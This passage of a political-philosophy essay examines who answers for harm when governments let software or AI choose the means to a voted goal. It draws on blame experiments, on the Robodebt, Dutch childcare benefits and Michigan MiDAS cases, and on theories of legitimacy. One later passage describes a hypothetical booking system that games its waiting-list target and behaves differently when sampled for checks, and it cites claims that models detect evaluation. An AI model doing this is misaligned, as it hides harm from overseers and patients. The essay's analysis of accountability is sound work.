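An official can also keep the final decision and use software only for advice. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether this protects the official from blame. Respondents in the United States read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison.

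Legal scholars had worried that a judge could deflect blame by following the algorithm, and would take more blame for overruling it. The first study, which combined samples of 923 and 1,842 people, gave little support to this. People put slightly more blame on a judge who followed the algorithm (by about 9 per cent of the scale) or overruled it (by about 6 per cent) than on one who decided alone. Whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both made no significant difference. In a second study, with 1,423 people, judges who had used the algorithm did not get significantly more or less blame than judges who had decided alone.

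Some respondents seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up the job of judging, though Ozer and colleagues warn that the evidence for this explanation is not very robust. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. This suggests that an official who keeps the final say cannot count on escaping blame by relying on software.

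Other research found that when people judged apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, they assigned less responsibility to a human decision-maker who had received advice, and the reduction was about the same whether the advice came from an AI system or a person. The results therefore conflict on whether advice protects an official at all, but in each case AI advice had about the same effect as human advice.

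Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers shifted blame much more than Ozer and colleagues' respondents did, and the designs may explain part of the difference. A receiver had seven points to share out, so taking more from B could mean taking less from A, whereas survey respondents could give both the judge and the algorithm the maximum blame. The judge also made the final decision in every version, while player A had delegated it. Having followed advice may be a weaker excuse than having let someone else decide. The minister in the waiting-list case could use the stronger excuse, since she let the system choose the method and did not review its choices.

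People who share a decision with a machine may feel no less responsible for it than people who share one with another person. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had people decide jointly with either another person or a machine how to divide money, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt.

### A vote on the goal and a machine that picks the means

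None of these experiments combines a vote on a goal with an AI system that chooses how to reach it. Chugunova and Luhan (2024) come fairly close in *Ruled by robots*, where they asked whether people prefer a human or an algorithm to decide how to redistribute money, and how they see its choices. In the die game, a single person gave the instructions, kept the proceeds, and could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. In the voting games, three people voted in full view of those they might hurt. A referendum voter has much less influence than these participants and may gain nothing, but the harm can be far worse.

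A survey experiment on blame could use the waiting-list case. Each respondent would read one of four versions, in which either a referendum or the minister alone sets the target, and either an AI system or a team of civil servants devises the delays. The harm, the warnings and the ministry's checks would stay the same. Respondents would rate the blame due to the yes voters, the minister and whoever devised or built the method separately, so that blaming one more would not require blaming another less. They could also say that nobody was to blame. If a popular mandate shields officials, the minister should get less blame in the referendum versions. If it shields them mainly when a machine picks the means, that drop should be larger in the AI versions.

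The survey would have to be large, because the effects in Ozer and colleagues' first study were only 0.16 to 0.28 of a standard deviation. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each version needs about 400 respondents. For the same chance of detecting that the referendum's effect is 0.2 standard deviations larger with AI than with civil servants, each of the four versions needs about 800.

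Testing whether voters ask for more when they don't have to name the method would take a game with real money, not a survey. Groups of 15, for example, could vote in secret on whether to pursue a shared bonus, and an AI agent would then look for a way to earn it. The agent would need an honest way to succeed, because otherwise everyone would know, as in the die game, that a vote for the goal was a vote to cheat. It could also succeed by quietly taking money from people outside the group. Some ballots would mention only the bonus, some would warn that the agent might harm outsiders, and some would describe the harmful method. If yes votes fell sharply only when the ballot described the method, that would suggest that voters accept harm more easily when it isn't described to them.

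The outsiders could then decide how much to take from the yes voters, the person who wrote the ballot and the person who switched the agent on. They should also say how they would punish the same people if the agent had happened to earn the bonus honestly. This would let the experimenters separate anger at the choice from anger at the result.

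## Who answered when automated government programmes did harm

Real scandals lack the controlled conditions of experiments, but they show what happens after harm becomes public, including whether ministers resign and who courts decide must pay. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are among the best documented. In both, a government tried to recover money from people who had supposedly claimed too much, and relied partly on software to do it.

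### Robodebt

Australians elected a Liberal-National Coalition government in September 2013. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, later led the Royal Commission into Robodebt. In her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she points out that budget control and debt reduction came second among the priorities in the Coalition's election manifesto. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". So the government could claim some electoral support for saving money, and perhaps for being strict. But civil servants devised the method after the election, so nobody had voted on it. The government expected its welfare package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

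The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people on benefits reported each fortnight with the totals their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly over the period of employment. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in six months, then lost her job and spent six months on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. If her employer gave the whole year as her period of work, the software would spread the money over 26 fortnights and count A$500 of undeclared income for each fortnight she was on benefits. The department would then demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to, and might add a 10 per cent penalty.

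Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so averaging income across fortnights could not by itself prove a debt. Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances, and compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year. The new scheme was to include 866,857 reviews covering three past years, with as little human involvement as possible. People had to disprove debts up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

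According to Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 of them. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) tells the story of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne who had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when the benefits agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, even though she had agreed to a repayment plan. She then could not afford medical care for her sick daughter. The article also links the scheme to suicides.

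Many people had reason to know that the method was unsound. In late 2014 lawyers inside the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. Morrison signed a February 2015 briefing that said the scheme would need new legislation. Less than two weeks later, a draft of the cabinet proposal said that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. In trials that year, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could have expected the software to average the incomes of most of the others.

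By the end of 2016 critics were publicly questioning the scheme's accuracy and legality. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal departments, concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The scheme continued until shortly after the solicitor-general, the government's second most senior lawyer, advised in September 2019 that it was unlawful.

The government paid for the harm with public money. In 2020 it settled a class action and cut every debt based on averaging to zero, and that June Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for the scheme (APRA, 2024). Besides refunds, the settlement provided A$112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission's evidence about what officials had known gave the claimants grounds to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Together, the two sums come to a little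 over A$30 for every enrolled voter, including those who had never supported the Coalition. Taxpayers also covered A$2.55 million in legal costs for the former prime ministers and other ministers who gave evidence to the inquiry, according to InQld (2023).

Individuals faced much lighter consequences. No minister resigned over the Robodebt scheme. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the Department of Human Services, had since moved to a defence post, which she left two weeks after the Royal Commission reported in July 2023. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times between them. Those still in the service faced reprimands, fines or demotions, but the commission could not impose such penalties on people who had left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme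 (2023) had recommended changing the law so that former officials could at least receive a formal disciplinary declaration.

In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission also referred six people, including Morrison and Campbell, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That body at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy commissioner took over. The resulting report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two retired officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015 Mark Withnell had misled colleagues in the other department about averaging, and in 2017 Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell.

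The anti-corruption commission did not refer either official to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Key admissions made during its own investigation could not be used in a criminal court. The commission can make witnesses answer questions, but their answers may then be unusable at trial, so getting an explanation can make punishment less likely. Some victims might accept less chance of punishment in return for an explanation. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". The day after the report came out, the attorney-general told parliament that every investigation arising from the Royal Commission had finished without a prosecution.

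### Whether Morrison should have asked

The two commissions disagree about Morrison in much the same way as people disagree about the health minister who never asked how the lists were falling. The Royal Commission held that Morrison knew in February 2015 that the department thought legislation was necessary, and that the March proposal contradicted this without explanation. It thought that if he had asked Wilson why, she would have told him that the other department had apparently changed its mind about averaging. In its view, he should have made this obvious inquiry, and by failing to do so he allowed cabinet to be misled.

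The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that the scheme was one of 51 budget proposals in Morrison's portfolio, in a budget season when meetings lasted four to six hours each. Departments often disagreed at first and settled their differences later, and ministers treated the final document as a guarantee from the department heads who had signed it. The commission also doubted that asking would have helped. It thought Morrison would probably have been told that his department now better understood how the scheme complied with the law, and that he would hardly have been at fault for believing it.

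The workload argument is serious, since no minister can redo the legal analysis of 51 proposals. The claim that a question would have achieved nothing is less convincing. Morrison could have asked to see the legal advice instead of asking for reassurance, and the commission thinks competent independent advice would very likely have stopped the scheme in that form. Thompson's standard, under which higher stakes require more care, also counts against a minister who asked nothing about a plan to review hundreds of thousands of people's benefits.

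Both commissions treat the minister's responsibility as wider than his personal fault. Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, an elected official must answer to parliament for every government decision, whether or not that official was at fault. The anti-corruption commission accepted that Morrison may have been responsible to cabinet for his department's failings in this sense, but it was investigating only dishonesty and bad faith. Morrison welcomed its findings, and AAP quotes him as saying, "The departmental advice and warranties provided to ministers were wrong." That may well be true, but under the convention a minister who received wrong advice should explain what his department did and must still answer for it.

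When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the class action settlement in 2021, he found that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. He added that proving they knew the scheme was unlawful was quite another thing. Negligence requires only that they should have known, but the gravest charges against the people involved required something closer to actual knowledge. Few people in Australia therefore met the threshold for punishment, although there was plenty of blame to assign.

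### What Australian voters did

The Coalition won elections in July 2016 and May 2019, the second after more than two years of public criticism of Robodebt. It lost in May 2022, after the Labor opposition had promised a Royal Commission, but the pandemic, the cost of living and Morrison's unpopularity also mattered, so the result alone cannot show how much Robodebt contributed. Slightly better evidence comes from the by-election held after Stuart Robert, one of the ministers who had overseen the scheme, retired in 2023. His party held the seat with a larger majority eight days after the Royal Commission published its report. The seat was safe and Robert was not on the ballot, so the result is weak evidence that voters forgave the party, but it is hard to read as punishment.

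People who voted for the Coalition in 2019 could have known about the complaints. Some may have dismissed them, like the readers who ignored reports of missing referrals in the waiting-list case. Their one good excuse was that the Ombudsman had investigated the scheme and found it lawful. A voter could reasonably have trusted that finding without knowing that an official had misled the Ombudsman.

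The Royal Commission did not blame voters. It came closest in the preface, where Holmes writes that welfare fraud was minuscule and that anti-welfare rhetoric is "easy populism, useful for campaign purposes". She adds that politicians largely set public attitudes and must lead the change in them. The Conversation calls this a challenge for Australians, though Holmes addresses it to their leaders. Her account seems a little generous to the public, because such rhetoric is useful in a campaign only if many voters like it. But voters can like a promise to be tough on fraud without approving of false debts.

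### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays working parents part of the cost of childcare, usually in advance, through the tax authority. In 2013 a television programme showed organised groups bringing people from Bulgaria to collect Dutch benefits they were not entitled to. The reports caused an outcry, and parliament pressed the government for tougher checks. Stopping fraud had support well beyond the governing parties, but the mandate was looser than in the waiting-list case because the issue was not put to a referendum and did not decide an election.

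The tax authority already read the law on childcare benefits very harshly. Parents who could not show that they had paid their full share of the fees might have to return the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €9,000 and was a few hundred euros short on her share could owe all €9,000. Officials treated some missing paperwork in much the same way, and often refused to let parents repay in instalments.

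From 2013 the authority also used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for the likelihood of errors. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International studied the model in 2021 and found that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

This model resembles modern AI more than Robodebt's averaging does, since nobody had written down the weight it gave to each factor. But it only helped choose which families the authority would check. A separate anti-fraud team reached many other families by investigating whole childcare agencies and stopping payments to their customers. The repayment rule, which people had chosen, then turned a check into a ruinous debt.

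Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or jobs. Authorities took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, although Statistics Netherlands found no clear evidence that the scandal had made this more likely. Nobody yet has a reliable count of the victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

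The tax authority was also warned early here. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and the public learned of it only in 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in August 2017, but the country's highest administrative court kept upholding the harsh reading of the law until October 2019.

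Two parliamentary inquiries spread the blame widely. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) criticised ministers, civil servants, judges and parliament, which had passed a law that made little allowance for hardship or honest mistakes. *Blind to People and the Law* (2024) examined anti-fraud policy more broadly, found failures in all three branches of the state and warned that it could happen again. Legislators rarely criticise their own institution so openly. But a finding that the whole state failed lets each minister, judge and official share the blame with many others, and it leaves open which of them could most easily have stopped the harm.

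### Resignations before an election

Menno Snel, the Dutch junior minister responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, resigned as leader of the Labour Party on 14 January 2021. The next day Mark Rutte's whole government resigned, and Rutte apologised to the parents. Eric Wiebes, Snel's predecessor as junior minister, left office at once, while Rutte and most of the others stayed on as caretakers.

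This was a much stronger response than Australia's, but it did the government less political damage than it seemed to. An election was already due on 17 March, and the resignation did not bring it forward. Rutte's party went from 33 seats to 34, and the four governing parties together went from 76 to 78 of the 150 seats. The same four then formed the next government. The Socialist Party, whose MP Renske Leijten had done as much as almost anyone to expose the scandal, fell from 14 seats to 9. The pandemic dominated the campaign, so the result does not mean that voters approved of what had happened to the parents.

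Voters may later have rewarded a critic. Pieter Omtzigt, who had pursued the scandal from inside one of the governing parties, founded a new party that won 20 seats in November 2023. He campaigned largely on better government, though voters also had other reasons to support him. His party lost all its seats two years later.

The Dutch finance ministry itself reported the tax authority to prosecutors in 2020, but in January 2021 they declined to prosecute, partly because the state has immunity for such acts. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The fine publicly recorded that the state had broken the law, but it mostly moved public money from one part of the state to another.

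### A repair that also went wrong

Since the end of 2020 the Dutch state has offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, with more for larger losses. The compensation budget is approaching €12 billion, and thousands of objections are still open, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The budget amounts to almost €900 per eligible voter, compared with €20 in the waiting-list case. That is enough to matter to a household, but because it is spread over years of general taxation, few voters will ever see it as the cost of a policy they supported.

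The government's progress letter for the first half of 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), reports that officials have finished nearly all the full assessments of parents. Payments for additional losses are slower. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation handling these claims was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to reach at least 675 for the government to meet its end-of-2027 target. The state may also owe more than it planned. In November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, and van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling in parliament (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

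Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo warning against the wrongdoing, is now the junior minister in charge of putting it right.

If NRC's figure is right, the state has paid at least €600 million to people it had not wronged in this way. The ministry is not asking for the money back. Hart van Nederland reports that senior officials and responsible politicians ignored several internal warnings about this, and that the errors delayed help for the real victims. Officials thus repeated part of the original failure by again pursuing a widely supported goal with a crude rule and ignoring colleagues who saw the problem. The case also shows a weakness in the idea that the state can simply pay when nobody can sort out the blame. Somebody still has to find out who was harmed and how, and a government ashamed of what it did may rush this work.

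### Michigan's fraud detector

Between October 2013 and August 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS classified many unemployment benefit claims as fraudulent without any human review. The state accused about 40,000 people, demanded penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits, and took money from wages and tax refunds. The state later rechecked about 22,000 of the fully automated decisions and found that 93 per cent did not involve fraud.

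Claimants sued agency officials and the private companies that had helped build and run the system. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed a claim against officials to go ahead because people have a clear right to notice and a hearing before the state takes their property. The largest payment came from the state itself, which agreed to pay US$20 million after the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that people could sue it for damages. Claimants who sued the state did not have to prove which official or contractor had made the decisive mistake.

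### Why few individuals paid a price

Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan all eventually paid victims with public money. Some officials and ministers lost posts or reputations, but nobody went to prison as a result of the inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch scandal. The inquiries found fault almost everywhere, so the lack of punishment is not strong evidence that harm can occur without anyone being at fault. Officials escaped punishment because they had retired, because the evidence was inadmissible, because the state had immunity, or because they had been careless when the law required dishonesty. A government could change several of these rules without having to settle any question about machines.

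None of the main inquiries assigned any blame to voters, who nevertheless paid as taxpayers. This fits the view that citizens can be liable without being at fault, but supports it only modestly, because the inquiries may have left voters out from tact as much as judgement. Legislators who want to be re-elected have little reason to tell voters that they share the guilt, and governments decide what most inquiries are asked to examine.

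The main limit of these cases is that people, rather than an AI system, chose the harmful methods. Civil servants chose the averaging that the software carried out. In the Netherlands, the model affected which families officials would examine, but people wrote and applied the repayment rule. The cases therefore illustrate the problem of many hands, with software making the harm faster and larger. None of them involves a minister like the careful one in the waiting-list case.

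This makes Robodebt weaker evidence that machines create harms for which no one is to blame. But it strengthens the worry that nobody will face consequences, because even these investigators, who had human culprits to look for, held few of them to account. The National Anti-Corruption Commission could establish that Withnell had deleted the reference to averaging from the cabinet proposal. If an AI system had come up with averaging by itself after launch, there would have been no such deletion to find, and no ignored warning from lawyers in 2014. Investigators would have had to rely on the system's own records and on whatever the officials had asked before switching it on.

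The victims of these programmes also knew that something had happened to them. They received letters demanding payment or saw money leave their accounts, and many complained for years until journalists, lawyers and MPs took notice. A patient whose referral never arrives gets no letter, so in the waiting-list case the pressure that eventually forced these governments to answer would have been much weaker, and might never have built up.

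## Whether unanswered harm undoes the legitimacy the vote supplied

After Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal, both states kept their right to make law, and hardly anyone suggested that the earlier elections no longer counted. The health ministry in the waiting-list case leans on its vote more heavily than those governments did, because "the voters approved the target" is its main defence. A critic could argue that this defence fails if nobody has to answer for what the ministry did:

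1. A vote makes the government's acts legitimate only if the public, or some body acting for it, can call somebody to answer for them.
2. When an AI system chooses the means, there is nobody to call.
3. So acts done by those means lack the legitimacy that the vote should have given them.

The argument concerns the government's right to act, not whether people believe it has that right. Some writers on AI treat these as the same thing. In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) describes legitimacy as a widespread belief that those in power are using it rightfully. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls opacity a legitimacy defect however accurate a system is, because people who cannot see how it works cannot form the beliefs that confer authority. But in the waiting-list case, people did form those beliefs, because they could not see how the system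 worked. If belief were enough, the ministry's conduct would have been legitimate until the newspapers found out.

### Authorisation and accountability

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin separates two accounts of what makes someone a representative. Hobbes's account defines a representative as someone people have authorised to act for them, while the other defines a representative as someone who must eventually answer to the people represented. She thought both were too formal, because neither covers what a representative should do between being authorised and being held to account.

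The same division applies to legitimacy. If legitimacy comes entirely from authorisation, the critic's first premise is false, because the referendum conferred it on the day of the vote and nothing later could undo it. The delays are a poor test of this view because they went beyond anything the voters had approved, so they would have been illegitimate even if the minister had answered every question about them.

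A better test is a harmful method that falls within the mandate. Suppose the system had honestly shortened the lists by moving most operations from small hospitals to large ones, and forty patients were seriously harmed because their follow-up care was now too far away. Voters could have expected something like this. Now suppose that a town which lost its surgical ward asks why the system chose that ward, and nobody can explain the choice, reverse it or lose their job over it. The vote for shorter lists doesn't answer the town's question, because voters did not choose between towns. Something seems to be missing, even though the authorisation was sound.

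Accountability alone is not enough either. If a general seized the health ministry, cut the lists and then submitted to a public inquiry and an election, the election would not make the seizure legitimate. A mandate and accountability both seem necessary. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) explains why by asking what power is for, how it is used, and who uses it. A vote can settle who has the right to govern, but how they govern must meet separate requirements: limits set in advance, known rules applied consistently, and a way for people to challenge decisions and replace those who made them.

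Lazar (2024) adds in the lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* that people who authorise a government partly indemnify it against its mistakes. They have less to complain about when it gets something wrong, and so do people who could have voted but did not bother. But the indemnity covers only officials who followed proper procedures. On this account, a minister answering for the forty patients could fairly appeal to the referendum if they had been careful, but not if they had merely set a target and ignored how it was met.

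Lazar also argues that authorisation itself depends on people being able to check what is going on. He imagines a town that appoints a hundred special constables to fine people for littering. A computer picks them at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day none of them can prove that they have any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any. The ministry is better off than the town because it can point to a public vote, but it cannot show that anybody with authority chose the method. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, a 2026 paper on how states use digital systems, similarly holds that accountability requires an unbroken chain of authorisation from those who govern back to the people they represent. In the waiting-list case, the chain runs from the voters to the minister to the purchase of the system, and stops there.

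Lazar's other point seems stronger. People can withdraw their authorisation, as they can withdraw consent, but only if they know enough to want to. Someone who lends a neighbour a car for a year and cannot find out how the neighbour uses it has in practice lost the power to ask for it back.

So the first premise is roughly right, though it would be too strong if it required voters themselves to call the decision-maker to account. A Mexican president serves a single term and can never face the voters again, and judges in many countries never face them at all. Their decisions can still be legitimate, because a president has to deal with a legislature and the courts, while judges must give reasons and a higher court can overrule them.

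### What makes the people who choose the means trustworthy

The ministry can also appeal to a respectable theory of democracy in which voters are not supposed to choose the means. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017) describes the philosopher Thomas Christiano's proposal that citizens should define society's aims and legislators should work out how to achieve them. Christiano thinks ordinary people are competent to discuss aims but would have to become experts in economics, sociology and political science to find the best means.

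*Democracy, Participation, and Information* (Christiano 2019) defends this arrangement against the view that ignorant voters cannot control anything. In surveys, between 30 and 60 per cent of people get basic political questions wrong. They know no more about what is in their food or how their machines work, yet they eat and drive without much trouble because they can rely on people who do. Christiano thinks this reliance is good, and that the real issue is whether a society gives people reliable cues about whom to trust.

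The ministry can draw less support from Christiano's theory than it might hope. On this theory, citizens are supposed to choose both their values and the trade-offs between them, precisely enough to guide policy. The referendum question covered whether people wanted shorter lists, but not what they would give up for them, so the voters did only half their job, or the people who wrote the question let them do only half. Christiano also admits that, besides choosing aims, people need reasonable confidence that the government is really pursuing them.

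Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, sets out four safeguards from Christiano's earlier work that could justify that confidence. Some experts share the citizens' aims and outlook (solidarity). People who partly understand a subject can check those who understand it better (overlapping understanding). Experts attached to rival parties compete to find fault with one another, and experts who prove dishonest or incompetent lose their posts and reputations.

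These safeguards act on the people around the booking system, not on the system itself, and a ministry can strengthen or neglect them. The system pursued the ministry's numerical target but did not share the patients' wish to see a doctor. No rival system was checking it for mistakes, and it had no reputation to protect. It also lacked the overlapping understanding that ordinarily lets a politician half understand a health economist, who half understands a surgeon. The engineers knew how they had trained the system and the family doctors knew which patients needed help, but nobody understood enough of both to connect them. The ministry could have repaired much of this by having doctors and engineers review the referral data together and by giving the opposition's experts access to it.

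Prijić-Samaržija agrees with most of Christiano's theory but thinks reliable safeguards are not enough if citizens have no evidence that they work, because citizens are then simply deferring. The waiting-list case supports this addition. The public's confidence seemed reasonable because it rested on a falling number, but that was the very number the system had corrupted. Published inspections by people who did not depend on the number would have been better evidence, and voters could have understood them without knowing any medicine.

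### Systems that nobody can follow

Some philosophers think that automated decisions lose legitimacy even if an official is willing to answer for them. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), gives "algocracy" as a name for government organised around algorithms, which structure and limit what people can do within it. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
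2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers know that this saves room, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions. He worries that people could come to depend on algorithms in the same way for public decisions, as useful systems are adopted one by one. He thinks citizens must be able to examine the factors a system uses, not just know its general purpose, though they need not examine every detail.

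Danaher's argument applies even when no one is harmed. A booking system that treated every patient well would still threaten legitimacy if nobody could understand how it worked. He accepts that good results also count towards legitimacy, so this threat must be weighed against other considerations. Lazar makes a similar point about a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do very well. That person seems less in control of their life than someone who makes the same choices for good reasons.

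Danaher doubts that the obvious remedy, having people review the system's decisions, will work. Some systems are too complex to review, and where review is possible, only a few experts can do it, so power passes from the algorithm to them. When critics reply that we already defer to experts, he calls this a compromise that we should probably overcome if we could, and adds that technology may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Christiano has the stronger argument on the first point. A large society relies on experts to get anything right, and a citizen who followed every hospital booking would have no time for anything else. Danaher's second point is more worrying, because overlapping understanding depends on gaps narrow enough for somebody to bridge.

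Lazar asks for less than Danaher does. He says a reasonably competent citizen must be able to establish that officials are using their power properly, which does not require an explanation of the mathematics. He also says people can reasonably tolerate some opaque systems. For example, they accept a medicine that works for unknown reasons because trials have tested it, they have grounds to trust their doctors, and their doctors share their goals. A hospital booking system could meet the first condition, since a ministry can measure whether patients get better. It fails the third if the ministry and the developer both gain from a lower count whether or not patients do.

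### Whether anyone can still answer

The critic's second premise is weaker than the first. Much of its appeal comes from the thought that nobody is to blame, but people can owe an answer without being at fault, as Kiener's lorry driver does. Parliament can question even a careful minister, remove her, order the ministry to repair the harm, and forbid it to use the system again. Removing her may seem unfair, but she does not own her post, and voters often remove governments for bad luck.

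*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* likewise requires somebody others can punish, remove or overrule, and treats the minister who answers to parliament as the traditional way to meet this requirement. AI does not abolish that arrangement, and the Albanian court similarly held that a technological tool cannot take over public accountability.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) offers some evidence that automated systems and accountability can coexist. Rost rates six arrangements for governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on several criteria, including accountability as Bovens defines it. He rates American medical device regulation, which had authorised more than 1,250 devices with AI by early 2025, as strong on accountability. Manufacturers must submit evidence before sale, a public database records harm, advisory committees ask questions, and the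 regulator can recall a product.

Software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend does worse, and Rost rates its accountability as strained. The best-known program is simple enough to audit, but its maker keeps the method secret, and no one has set up a system for investigating its errors. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it, the court required written warnings and said that the score must not determine the sentence. The ratings are one person's judgement of six cases, but the simpler technology has the weaker accountability, which suggests that accountability is missing mainly where no one has arranged for it.

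The second premise can still turn out true in two ways. First, an official may have a duty to answer but no explanation to give, which is the public accountability gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. Second, nobody can demand an answer about a harm that nobody has noticed, as when no one asked the minister about the delays for two years. Rost notes that recent models can detect when people are evaluating them and change their behaviour, and he thinks disclosure stops being an adequate remedy at that point. The version of the booking system that spared the doctors' random sample changed its behaviour in this way. Parliament could hold the minister to account for launching such a system but would not know that it needed to.

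### How much legitimacy is lost

Even if both premises hold for a while, because the harm is hidden or the official in charge is only a figurehead, the conclusion could mean several things.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI and the balance of power, says that when an algorithm's legitimacy fails, the institution that delegated power to it can lose legitimacy too. That is quite likely as a prediction about public trust, but it goes too far as a claim about the government's right to act. If the ministry had also opened evening clinics to meet the target, with doctors and managers answering for them in the usual way, it would be strange to say that the clinics had lost their authority because of what the software did elsewhere. Cancelling the whole mandate would also punish the voters, who still want shorter lists and did nothing to forfeit them.

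The view at the other extreme, that only the harmful acts lose legitimacy, is too narrow. Courts often work this way, cancelling an unlawful decision and leaving the law behind it in place. When the Australian government cut the Robodebt debts to zero, the rest of the benefits system carried on. But if the ministry could not have explained or corrected any of the system's choices, the patients it happened to treat well were also subject to a power that nobody controlled. Lazar thinks that illegitimate power wrongs the whole political community, even when a particular decision was good, and that it usually makes sense to judge a system of decisions instead of each decision separately.

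The loss of legitimacy therefore seems limited to the delegation. The ministry lacks the right to let this system choose the methods on these terms, but the target and the government's other powers remain legitimate. The loss is also a matter of degree, since officials can be more or less able to explain the harm, and parliament more or less able to intervene. It would spread if the government learned of the delays and refused to discuss them. The government would then be using the mandate to avoid answering, and people would have reason to doubt its other acts under the same mandate.

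Lazar distinguishes resisting a government from resisting one of its decisions. For example, a family doctor who discovers that the system is holding back a referral may reasonably telephone the specialist directly, but this doesn't give her a right to ignore the ministry's rules on prescribing.

The critic's argument is also about whether somebody can be made to answer for harm, not whether anybody eventually suffers for it. Otherwise, a government would retrospectively lose its authority whenever an investigation was botched. Few officials faced consequences for Robodebt, but inquiries could question them and courts could stop the scheme, whose main defect was that it was unlawful.

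### The comparison with human bureaucracy

A defender of the ministry can object that this argument would also count against human bureaucracies, which have always spread responsibility so widely that it is hard to tell who is responsible. Officials often cannot say why they decided as they did, and the reasons they give may be invented afterwards. People still regard their decisions as legitimate, so it seems unfair to demand more of software.

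This is partly correct. An arrangement does not become illegitimate merely because it includes a machine, and a ministry whose civil servants could never be questioned would be open to the same criticism. Lazar replies that institutions can show which procedure an official followed, what evidence she used, whether she treated like cases alike, and who authorized her, all without having to read anyone's mind. Civil servants can usually supply this information, and he thinks people who use algorithms could too.

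Governments also surround their bureaucracies with a great deal of law, because legislators long ago ran into the problem of delegating to people who know more than they do and may have aims of their own. Nicholas Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons for AI from American administrative law, the rules that bind government agencies. He is mainly interested in AI systems that help to govern other AI, and calls his analysis preliminary, but the rules fit the health ministry quite well:

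- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be very explicit when it delegates a question of major importance.
- The agency must give its true reasons for a decision, not justifications it thought of later.
- Courts take a "hard look" at whether the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons, even if they can't judge whether it reached the best answer.
- The agency must usually announce a proposed rule and consider comments from the people it would affect.

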